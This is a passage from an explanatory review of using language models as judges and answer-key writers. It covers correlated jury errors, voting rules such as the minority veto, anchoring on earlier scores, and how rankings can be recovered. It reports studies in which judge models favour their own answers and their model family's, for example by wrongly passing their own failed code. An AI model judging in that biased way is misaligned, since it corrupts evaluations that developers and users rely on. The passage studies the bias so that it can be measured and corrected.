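For comparison, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 5.8 votes on the main set and between 4.0 and 4.8 on the second set and the stories. These figures are probably too high. The correct label is whichever one most annotators chose, so a mistake that most of them make isn't counted. The estimate also draws labels at random from the pool instead of following ten particular people from question to question.

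This single-author study tested models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks with two or three possible answers. Judges that mark long essays may make more varied mistakes. Newer models may differ too, although Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their wrong answers.

The judges in these tests also worked without an answer key. When a jury scores answers against a model-written key, errors in the key are another source of shared mistakes, and adding judges doesn't remove them.

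### The best judge and the average judge

These results seem to contradict the 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, whose panel of three small models matched human judgments better than GPT-4 did. Kohli says the results differ because the earlier study compared its panel with the average individual judge, not the best one. That explanation is incomplete, since *LLM-FACETS* cites the same study as evidence that a panel beats a single frontier judge. But GPT-4 could have been the largest judge in the comparison without being the best. On one question set, Claude 3 Haiku, a panel member, did slightly better alone than the panel did.

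An invented example shows how a jury can be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best. Suppose judge A is wrong on 16 of 100 questions, and judges B and C are each wrong on 30. B and C are both wrong on 24 questions, including all 16 that A gets wrong. The majority is then wrong on those 24 questions, which makes it 76% accurate. This is above the judges' average of 74.7% but below A's 84%, because B and C outvote A on eight questions that A gets right.

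Similarly, in the nine-judge panel, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the majority's accuracy on the main set by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges raised it by less. Results on clinical summaries are consistent with this. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* found that single reasoning models agreed with human graders more closely than workflows with several cooperating models, although the models in such workflows don't necessarily vote.

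However, a designer can't pick the best judge without human labels, and the best judge changes with the task. Qwen3-32B led on the main set of sentence pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on the chatbot answers. A jury is a reasonable protection against choosing a bad judge when there are no labels, but one well-chosen judge may be cheaper and more accurate if labels are available.

### Blind spots that a whole jury shares

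*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) shows which errors a jury can cancel out and which it can't. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote questions about patients, and local clinicians and five models answered them. Rwandan clinicians and five judge models then rated about 3,000 of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Two clinicians rated each answer separately, then discussed any marks that differed by more than one point.

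The researchers called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was a 95% probability that its expected mark was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four of the 11 criteria. A plain average of all five judges met it on only one. A weighted jury met it on five, but the researchers tested it on the same clinicians' scores they had used to fit its weights.

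Averaging helped where judges erred in opposite directions. For example, GPT-5 marked more harshly than the clinicians, and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more leniently. When the language changed from English to Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, Google's medical model MedGemma became more lenient and GPT-5 harsher, but the judges' plain average moved no further from the clinicians' marks.

One criterion was how well an answer avoided bias based on age, gender, race, ethnicity or social position. The clinicians saw such bias in some answers, but nearly every judge gave every answer full marks. Weighting the judges differently cannot correct this, because any weighted average of five 5s is 5.

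Checking only the agreement among judges would not have revealed the problem. The judges agreed with one another more than the clinicians did, with a mean kappa of 0.53 between two judges and 0.32 between two clinicians, but the mean kappa between a judge and a clinician was 0.22.

Some of the judges also gave more credit for length than the clinicians did. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher mark rose by a factor of 1.20 for the clinicians, 1.98 for the open model GPT-OSS, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. Since these judges all favored length, averaging their marks dilutes the bias but doesn't cancel it.

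The clinicians' marks may also be wrong. Clinicians favoured answers written by other clinicians, and Williams and colleagues point out that medicine often has no agreed right answer. The judges' prompt was fairly simple and left out Rwandan clinical guidelines, so a fuller prompt might have narrowed the gap. The form of the criteria may matter too. OpenAI's medical benchmark, HealthBench, uses separate yes-or-no criteria for each case, and GPT-4.1 reportedly matched doctors on all 34 criteria that OpenAI compared.

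There is weaker evidence that judges and the models they judge have similar ideas of good behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own habits and grouped the replies into five traits. The models then answered ordinary requests, which produced 2,500 samples of behaviour. Three judges rated the samples, but none rated models from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated 300 of the samples.

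One of the traits was responsiveness, roughly how far a model adapts to the user and engages with the request. Here, the models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The link between self-descriptions and judges' ratings remained after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

The finding holds for only one of the five traits. The difference between the two correlations is barely significant (p = 0.042) and isn't corrected for testing several traits, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive, not established. If the pattern is real, a researcher who validated the questionnaire against a jury would wrongly conclude that it worked, and checking whether the judges agree with each other wouldn't reveal the mistake.

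The judges and humans differed more clearly on verbosity, which here means adding unrequested disclaimers, introductions and offers. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. The judges apparently rated verbosity mostly by length.

### What other voting rules can do

If judges share a known tendency, a voting rule other than majority vote can offset some of it. If each judge accepts 75% of wrong answers, Condorcet's theorem implies that adding judges makes the majority more likely to accept a wrong answer. A majority of three such judges accepts 84% of wrong answers, and a majority of nine accepts 95%, even if the judges err independently.

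Judges this lenient exist, as the National University of Singapore figures in the previous section showed. Those figures come from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models.

A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues replaced it with a *minority veto*, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 jurors vote against it. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The largest error in any candidate's estimated share of valid feedback fell from 4.8 percentage points to 2.8.

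The veto was also less affected by missing votes. Almost a tenth of the verdicts were unusable, mainly because judges returned them in the wrong format. Until the researchers repaired some of these, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, while the veto's results hardly changed.

But a veto needs at least one judge to object, and more than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught it. Letting a single judge reject feedback would have caught most of the rest, but it could also have thrown out as much as 42% of the valid feedback, because the judges unanimously accepted only 58% of it.

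The threshold of four also depends on the candidates. Jain and colleagues chose it using human labels for six models, whose feedback was between 86% and 95% valid. For a candidate whose feedback is 93% valid, the veto would accept 0.955 × 93 + 0.691 × 7, or about 94%, because wrong rejections and wrong acceptances nearly cancel out. If the same rates applied to a candidate whose feedback was only 60% valid, the veto would accept about 85%, an inflation of 25 points.

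Other methods estimate how reliable each judge is and weight the votes accordingly. The best known, Dawid–Skene, dates from 1979 and needs no human labels. It uses the jury's votes as a first guess at the right answers, estimates each judge's error rates from that guess, revises the answers by giving reliable judges more weight, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing. The method assumes that judges err independently among items with the same right answer. When most judges share a mistake, it tends to treat the mistake as correct and give less weight to the judges who avoided it.

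Kohli tried this method on the nine-judge panel. It lowered accuracy on the main set from 72.0% to 70.7%, and its largest gain was on the stories, from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their accuracy against the human labels gave 72.2% on the main set. A third method, which gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped, raised accuracy on the chatbot answers from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on the stories from 88.7% to 86.2%. Apart from this unstable method, no weighting closed more than 11% of the gap to independent judges on any task.

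Jain and colleagues had more success with a different use of reliability estimates. Let g be the share of a candidate's outputs that are valid, s a judge's sensitivity and f its false acceptance rate. The share of outputs that the judge accepts is then

accepted share = g × s + (1 − g) × f

With 14 candidates and 14 judges, there are 196 accepted shares and 42 unknown numbers, one for each candidate and two for each judge. The researchers looked for the values of the unknowns that best fitted the shares. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because excellent candidates and lenient judges produce similar accepted shares. With human labels for one candidate, the method did about as well as the best veto. With labels for five, the largest error on the remaining candidates averaged 1.2 points.

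This is consistent with the poor results of weighted voting. Weighted voting is meant to identify which answers are right, and it fails where the judges make the same mistakes. The equation only estimates how many answers are right, so a researcher who knows that judges accept three quarters of wrong answers can correct the total without knowing which wrong answers got through. The correction assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every candidate, which is false if judges favour models from their own family.

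### Judges who see earlier scores

A jury loses even more independence when its members see earlier scores. This can easily happen in systems that revise a text several times, because the previous score often stays in the next judge's prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, scored from 0 to 5. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria. Others also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text.

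Across 192,000 attempted evaluations, seven of the eight judges gave lower marks when the prompt included this history. Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while the drop for Llama 3.1 8B was too small to distinguish from zero. With a pass mark of 4 points, the share of texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed fell by 22 percentage points.

The mere presence of a low earlier score may shift a mark. On one creative writing text, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and it made little difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, though, higher earlier scores led to higher marks.

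A second experiment used real data from a system that checks marketing messages for forbidden content. People had sorted 441 messages into three classes, and an earlier classifier had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when it saw the label. On the other 219 messages, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when it was shown a deliberately wrong label.

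Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the history prevented this loss of accuracy. The same warning didn't reduce the shift in a separate test on numerical scores, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore recommend leaving such information out of the prompt where possible.

Their main experiment used only 20 texts and only low earlier scores. The prompt also mentioned a revision and an attempt number, so the effect can't be attributed to the score alone. The researchers tested judges one at a time, not as a jury. Still, if a judge's mark moves towards an earlier one, it will also take on some of the earlier judge's error. If this raised the correlation in a nine-judge panel from 0.39 to 0.6, the panel would be worth 1.55 votes instead of 2.18.

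The same risk applies to juries that deliberate. Williams and colleagues plan to test model judges that discuss their marks. The Rwandan clinicians marked separately before they talked. If a jury of models did the same, researchers could compare the marks from before and after the discussion to see whether it corrected errors or spread them.

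## How judges and key writers favour their own model family

In a 2026 test of medical answers, Claude Opus 5 was both a candidate and a judge, and it ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones. The other seven judges also ranked its answers best on average, so its high self-ranking is not clear evidence of bias. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers above 89.5% of the competing ones, although the other judges placed them in the middle of the field.

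*Self-preference* means that a judge scores its own answers higher than equally good answers by other models. *Family preference* is the same bias towards models that share a developer or lineage with the judge or key writer. To measure either, researchers need a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge being tested.

### How to tell favour from quality

Verified answers are the most direct standard. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two benchmarks whose criteria a program can check. One, IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions such as "no commas". The other, LiveCodeBench, runs the candidate's code against hidden tests. Twelve models from five families answered the questions, then judged for each criterion whether an answer met it. The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer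 had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed them:

self-preference ratio = false acceptance rate on own answers / mean false acceptance rate on answers from other families

A judge that is equally lenient towards everyone has a ratio of 1, however lenient it is.

Where no verified answers exist, researchers can compare a judge with outside judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this in the medical test, which used 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each of the eight models answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The measure is

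self-preference = mean place given by the seven other judges − place given by the answer's own model

All the judges rank the same answer, so its quality cancels out. The places in the table follow from the published win rates, and the last column is the published measure.

| Judge | Place it gave its own answers | Place the other judges gave them | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
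| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Qwen 3.8 27B's self-preference would not show in its win rate alone, because it ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the others. The measure also limits how much self-preference a highly ranked model can show. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its self-preference could hardly have exceeded the 0.97 places it showed.

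GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet it still ranked them near the top. A judge that scores all answers strictly can seem not to favour its own if researchers only compare its scores with those of other judges.

The weakness of this method is that the outside judges may be biased too. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), which uses a similar formula. It subtracts a model's mean rank according to its peers from its rank according to itself, so a negative result means self-preference. Suppose three equally good models each rank themselves first. A fair average place would be 2, so each has moved itself up by one place. But each model's two peers also put themselves first, so they place it at 2.5 on average, and the formula gives 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. With three models, the peers'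 own self-preference exaggerates the result by half. With eight, it would exaggerate the result by a seventh, and correcting for this would reduce the 1.22 places in the medical test to about 1.07.

Comparing a judge with peer models can also understate its bias. Peers from the same family as the judge, or with similar preferences, favour the same answers, and a preference that all the models share cancels out entirely. Only human review or verified answers can reveal such a preference, and even the doctors' review in the medical test was incomplete.

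*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs of equally good answers. Two models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers of 20 models to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. The researchers measured how often a judge picked its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't include its own answers. As a check, three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality. On pairs chosen to be difficult, the experts and the models agreed 79.8% of the time on whether two answers were equal, so some of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal to a human reader.

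### Self-preference with criteria that leave no room for taste

Checkable criteria did not remove self-preference on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that it isn't only a matter of style. GPT-5's code failed 337 of 5,685 tests, and GPT-5 as a judge wrongly passed 128 of these failures, or 38%. This was about 20 times the rate at which it wrongly passed failures by models from other families (1.9%). The same ratio was 6.0 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B.

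GPT-5 also wrote the best code, and a strong programmer's mistakes may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues tested this explanation by looking only at the 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as Claude's, with a margin of error from 3 to 13. Harder-to-spot mistakes therefore seem to explain only part of the ratio of 20.

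The effect on the score is also smaller than a ratio of 20 suggests. The 128 wrongly passed tests raise GPT-5's score by 2.3 percentage points. By the same calculation, GPT-5's leniency towards Claude Sonnet 4.5 raises that model's score by about 0.9 points, because Claude's code fails more tests, giving the judge more chances to err.

A model can show this kind of self-preference just by repeating a mistake. If GPT-5 misreads a programming task when it writes the code, it may misread the task again when it judges the code, and so miss the error. The ratio can't distinguish such a repeated mistake from a preference for familiar code.

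The medical benchmark HealthBench is more subjective, with 48,562 criteria that cover tone and communication as well as accuracy. No program can check these criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large judges from different model families as the standard. Relative to how it scored candidates in general, GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9. Gemma's bias does not seem to come only from weak judges' tendency to overrate weak candidates, because it raised the scores of two even weaker Llama models by less than 2 points.

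The judges favoured themselves more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria without a topic label, although the size of the difference is very uncertain. On IFEval, self-preference was considerably stronger when judges picked the better of two answers than when they marked single criteria or gave one overall score. A direct comparison may make it easier for a judge to recognize its own answer.

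### Stronger judges and larger juries

Choosing a more capable judge may not reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues report that greater capability was often unrelated to self-preference and sometimes went with more of it. They tested this on their 20 models, after excluding any that couldn't pick the better answer from clearly unequal pairs at least 80% of the time.

The coding results show the same pattern. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and had the highest self-preference ratio. The ratio is high partly because a judge that catches nearly all of the other models' mistakes has a very small denominator, but GPT-5 also had the largest gap in percentage points. Letting a judge reason longer didn't reduce self-preference either. At every reasoning setting tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate on IFEval than at its default setting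 (about 92% instead of 84%), but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

Juries reduce self-preference. When five judges from different families voted on the LiveCodeBench answers, the ratio fell from 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's code and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code. On IFEval, where the ratios were already small, no reduction was statistically clear.

A majority vote doesn't remove all of the favouritism, because judges share some errors. On LiveCodeBench, the judges agreed more often than chance even on tests that all twelve candidates had failed. The correct verdict on those tests is always "failed", so this agreement means that several judges wrongly passed the same failures. If a candidate's own model sits on a jury of five, the candidate probably has that model's vote and needs only two of the other four judges to make the same mistake.

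It is less clear which juries reduce self-preference most. Pombal and colleagues formed all 2,497 possible juries of two to six of their judges and concluded that choosing accurate members helped most and mixing model families helped a little. But their regression, as published, predicts the average self-preference of the individual members, not of the jury's vote. It also links higher accuracy with more self-preference. The drop from 20 to 4.2 is better evidence that voting helps, but it comes from a single jury.

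### Favour towards relatives

Replacing a judge with another model from the same developer doesn't remove the bias. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed for GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, as for unrelated models.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied such relatives in four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge evaluated its own answers. Judges compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. An answer earned one point if a judge preferred it in both orders and half a point if the verdict changed with the order.

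Comparing the points a judge gives its own family with the points it gives other families is a misleading way to test for family preference, as the table shows. All figures are percentages of the available points.

| Family | From its own judge | From the three other judges | What its judge gave the other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 46.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 48.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 48.6 |
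| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 50.1 |

Judges favoured their own model family by an average of 6.7 points, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 8.4. This estimate comes from comparing the first two columns, which keeps the answers the same and changes only the judge. Qwen and Yi each gained 7.6 points from their own judge, Gemma gained 8.4 and Llama gained 3.4. Comparing one judge's scores for different families mixes this bias with differences in answer quality. The Qwen judge gave its own family 16 points more than it gave the others, and the Yi judge gave its own family slightly less, partly because Qwen's answers were the best in the test and Yi's were the worst.

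These figures may understate the preference. More than half of the verdicts changed with the order of the answers, and each such pair counted as a tie, which hides any preference the judge had. On pairs with stable verdicts, the gain was 21 points, but these pairs aren't representative because some judges were much more stable than others.

Human labels support the view that quality doesn't explain the gain. Two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and the researchers could match 248 of these with the judges' verdicts. The estimated family preference barely changed when they took the human verdicts into account. The annotators often disagreed, so small differences in quality could still have gone unnoticed.

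In the medical test, judges placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't isolate favouritism towards the other model in the family. If judges had favoured only their own answers, the average would have been roughly half of the 1.22 places found for single models. It was no lower than that figure, which suggests that judges favoured the other model's answers nearly as much as their own.

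### Why hiding names barely helps

Many evaluations hide the candidates' names from the judges. To test whether this matters, Ansari and colleagues had judges rank the answers to 200 questions twice, once without names and once with them. Showing the names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. Self-preference was 1.26 places when judges ranked the answers to 100 questions without criteria.

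The judges must therefore respond to something in the text, possibly its familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, given the text before it, and text that resembles its own output gets higher probabilities. In the test by Awuni and colleagues, answers from a judge's own family were about twice as predictable to it per word part as answers from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. Familiarity may still not cause the preference, since something else could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated. Testing this would require an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

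Pombal and colleagues found less support for this explanation. On LiveCodeBench, the nine open models still favoured their own code when the comparison covered only the most predictable quarter of the answers. This favouritism was more closely related to self-recognition. The researchers asked each judge whether it had written a given program. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge said yes about its own code and 0.72 when it said no. This doesn't show that recognition causes the favouritism, because a judge may recognize its own work by the same features that make it overrate the work.

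In the medical test, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. This length effect can't explain the main result, because that result comes from comparing how different judges ranked the same answer.

### Preference leakage

A model can be related to a judge from a different developer. Companies often train a new model on text written by another company's model, because this costs less than paying people to write it. Suppose a start-up trains a chatbot on 50,000 answers from a GPT model, and a benchmark uses that GPT model as a judge. The chatbot has learned to write like the judge, so the judge may give it higher scores whether or not its answers are good. Researchers call this bias *preference leakage*.

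Pombal and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Li, Sun and colleagues, *Preference Leakage*, which found that judges favour models trained on data the judges generated. By the same logic, judges would also favour models trained on data from other models in their family. Familiarity is a plausible explanation, because training a candidate on a model's text makes the candidate's answers more predictable to that model.

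Preference leakage is hard to rule out because a candidate model's name doesn't reveal its training data. If the "unrelated" models have learned from the judge's output, they receive some of the same favour, which makes the differences measured above too small.

### How key and test writers favour themselves

A model that writes the test can gain an advantage before any judge reads an answer. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, including the answer keys. Each model then took its own test, the others' tests and a benchmark written by people. Because the tests differed in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of all seven models on the same test. A model's self-bias is this ratio on its own test minus the ratio on the human-written benchmark.

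The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, but these aren't percentage points of accuracy. In mathematics, if the average model scored 60% on both the human test and a model's own test, a model that scored 60% on the human test would score about 66% on its own.

To find the source, the researchers changed one ingredient at a time:

| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
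|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the model's own key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Most of the advantage came from wrong keys. A model scored against a key it wrote tends to repeat its own mistakes, so c in the formula for inflation is close to 1. This happens even if the judge favours no model, and it undermines the argument of Naser and colleagues that errors in a key affect all candidates equally. Models related to the key writer can also gain, as Kim and colleagues found when they used one model's answers as the key.

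The figures are approximate. The three effects add up to more than the total, so they must overlap. The test of question choice used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators. Some models had probably been trained on the human benchmark, which would make their results on it too high and their measured self-bias too low.

Xu and colleagues separated the effect of writing a test from that of judging it in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages with little online material, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three then translated them into English. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, its advantage grew to 0.26 to 0.55 places.

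One cause of this bias was garbled source text. In 22.3% of Gemini's source texts, sequences of four words repeated at least ten times. Models translated their own garbled texts better than other models did.

A key can also favour a candidate that supplied part of it. In *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026), the candidates were two human annotators who marked personal information in customer-service messages. When they disagreed and no third person stepped in, the software nearly always put annotator A's version in the key, an undocumented rule. A beat B by 2.83 points against this key on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of items an annotator finds with the share of their marks that are right. A was 0.12 points behind B when scored against an independent expert's key.

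On the 135 messages where the key copied neither annotator, A trailed the other annotator by 0.09 points. The margin of error on A's lead runs from −4.5 to +4.5 points, so the sample is too small to show whether any real lead remains. The study involved people, and Kulshreshtha and colleagues don't claim that models would show an effect of the same size. But a benchmark that chooses its key from the candidates' answers would have the same flaw.

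### Tests that found little or no favour

Not every test finds self-preference. In Naser and colleagues' engineering benchmark, the three judges were about as strict with candidates from their own developers as with the rest. On HealthBench, the two Llama judges were stricter with their own answers than with those of other models. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly credited 17% of the criteria that its own answers had failed, compared with 24% for unrelated models. The two Claude judges were also slightly stricter with their own answers.

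Some of these differences depend on which candidates a judge's treatment of itself is compared with. When Pombal and colleagues used only similarly good candidates on HealthBench, Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13 and Qwen 3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 0.71, so it does seem to judge itself more harshly on this benchmark. But its ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.34, which suggests that the task matters as much as the judge.

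Other null results may reflect a lack of data. On IFEval, only two of the twelve judges clearly favoured themselves. But GPT-5's answers failed just 32 criteria, and its true ratio, estimated at 1.47, could have been anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. Averaging across judges can also hide self-preference. On HealthBench, a single estimate for all the judges was close to zero, partly because those that favoured themselves cancelled out those that didn't.

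A key may limit the influence of a judge's own preferences by giving it something to compare an answer with, which could explain the result in the engineering benchmark. But that result concerns only the judges. To find out whether their shared key favoured GPT-5, researchers would have to rescore the same answers with a key from another source, as Kulshreshtha and colleagues did with the expert's key.

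## When the ranking survives although the scores are wrong

Many readers of a benchmark only want to know which model is better. Naser and colleagues use this point to defend their engineering benchmark, in which models wrote the answer keys, answered the questions and marked the answers. They give four arguments for trusting its ranking.

Naser and colleagues argue that errors in the keys affect all candidates equally. They also claim that the models involved share no training pipeline, which is doubtful. Their remaining arguments use the scores of the three strongest candidates, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. All three scored at least 4 out of 5 on 68.8% of the questions. Naser and colleagues reason that if one of those keys were wrong, at least one of the three would have answered differently and lost marks. The strong candidates scored 3 or lower on only 1.7% of the questions,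 and Naser and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit on the share of keys with made-up content.

These figures can't rule out shared mistakes. If GPT-5 Mini wrote a wrong key and all three candidates made the same mistake, they would score well, and the question would count as evidence that the key is right. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models are especially likely to agree on wrong answers. The 1.7% also depends on a strict test, which apparently treats a key as suspect only if all three candidates score badly. If one dissenting candidate is enough, as the paper's argument from agreement implies, 31.2% of the keys are suspect. Most of the low marks on those questions probably come from the candidates' own mistakes, but the scores aren't enough to tell how many.

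A strict judge takes roughly the same amount off every score, which leaves the order unchanged. A wrong key affects candidates unequally, because it takes marks from some and gives others marks they haven't earned.

### When every candidate faces the same error rates

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, worked out when judged scores reveal the true order of the candidates although nobody knows the right marks. With right-or-wrong marks, the share of answers that a judge accepts again depends on the share p that are right, the judge's sensitivity s and its false acceptance rate f:

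judged score = f + (s − f) × p

If the judge accepts right answers at the same rate s for every candidate, and wrong answers at the same lower rate f, a candidate with a higher true score p always gets a higher judged score. The ranking is then correct even if the judge is poor, but the gaps between candidates shrink. The judge in the earlier example, with s at 90% and f at 30%, turned true scores of 60% and 90% into 66% and 84%, shrinking a 30-point gap to 18 points.

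The true scores remain unknown even with unlimited questions, because an imperfect judge and a perfect one can produce the same judged scores. Judged scores of 66% and 84% could also come from a perfect judge and two candidates that answer 66% and 84% of the questions correctly.

A judge that favours its own answers violates the condition of equal error rates. Vossler and colleagues prove that the true order can still be recovered from right-or-wrong marks if each judge treats all other candidates alike and there are at least two judges and four candidates. Their method ignores the marks each judge gives itself and places every candidate relative to two models that aren't judges.

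In the following invented example, models 1 and 2 are both judges and candidates, while models 3 and 4 are only candidates. The judges have different error rates, so a score of 59 from one can't be compared directly with a 78 from the other.

| | True score | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 | ignored | 59 |
| Model 2 | 80 | 78 | ignored |
| Model 3 | 50 | 60 | 45 |
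| Model 4 | 90 | 84 | 73 |

When model 1 is the judge, its scores place model 2 three quarters (18/24) of the way from model 3 to model 4. When model 2 is the judge, its scores place model 1 half way between them, so model 2 is better than model 1. The judges' error rates cancel out in these fractions, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers agree on which temperature is half way between freezing and boiling.

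In their experiments, Vossler and colleagues go further and exclude every score that a judge gives to a model from its own family. This protects a ranking against judges' bias toward their own families, but not against an answer key biased toward a candidate.

### Why grades can hide the order

The engineering benchmark uses five grades instead of right and wrong. Vossler and colleagues prove that with three or more grades, the true ranking of the candidates can be impossible to recover, even with unlimited data and the same error rates for every candidate.

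In an invented example, a judge grades two candidates, X and Y, on a scale from 1 to 3. The upper rows of the table show the judge's grades, and the lower rows show true grades that could underlie them.

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, as judged | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.10 |
| Y, as judged | 45% | 10% | 45% | 2.00 |
| X, true grades if the judge is lenient | 20% | 75% | 5% | 1.85 |
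| Y, true grades if the judge is lenient | 45% | 15% | 40% | 1.95 |

If the judge is always right, X is better. But suppose the judge gives a 3 to a third of the answers that deserve a 2, and makes no other mistakes. The true grades in the lower rows would produce exactly the marks in the upper rows, and Y would be better. This lenient judge treats both candidates the same way and never marks a better answer below a worse one. More questions would make the judged percentages more precise, but we still couldn't tell which kind of judge had produced them. Vossler and colleagues show that adding judges doesn't solve the problem either.

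They explain the result with a geometric picture. On a three-grade scale, a candidate's shares of 1s, 2s and 3s add up to 100%, so they fix a point in a triangle whose corners stand for all 1s, all 2s and all 3s. The judge's marking patterns define a smaller triangle inside it, where each corner shows how the judge marks answers that truly deserve one particular grade. For a perfect judge, the two triangles coincide.

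A candidate's true grades determine where its point lies within the judge's triangle. If most of its answers deserve a 3, for example, the point lies near the corner for true 3s. Without human marks, researchers can see the candidates' points but not the judge's triangle. Several triangles can fit around the same points and imply different rankings of the candidates. With only two grades, the triangle becomes a line segment. Moving the ends of the segment changes the candidates' estimated scores but not their ranking, unless the ends swap places.

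Scoring errors are most likely to change the order of candidates with similar marks. If one candidate receives mostly 1s and another mostly 3s, almost any plausible judge would rank them in the same order.

### A strong candidate that falls behind

A faulty key produces unequal error rates even when the judge compares every answer with the key in the same way. In the earlier example, the key was right on 80 of 100 questions, and candidates A and B were right on 70 and 90. The example now also includes candidate C, which is right on 75 and belongs to the key writer's family, and candidate D, which is right on 95. As before, a stronger solver is right on every question that a weaker one is right on.

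When A, B or D gets a question wrong that the key also gets wrong, its answer matches the key's 60% of the time. C's matches 97% of the time, the rate Kim and colleagues measured for two closely related Llama models.

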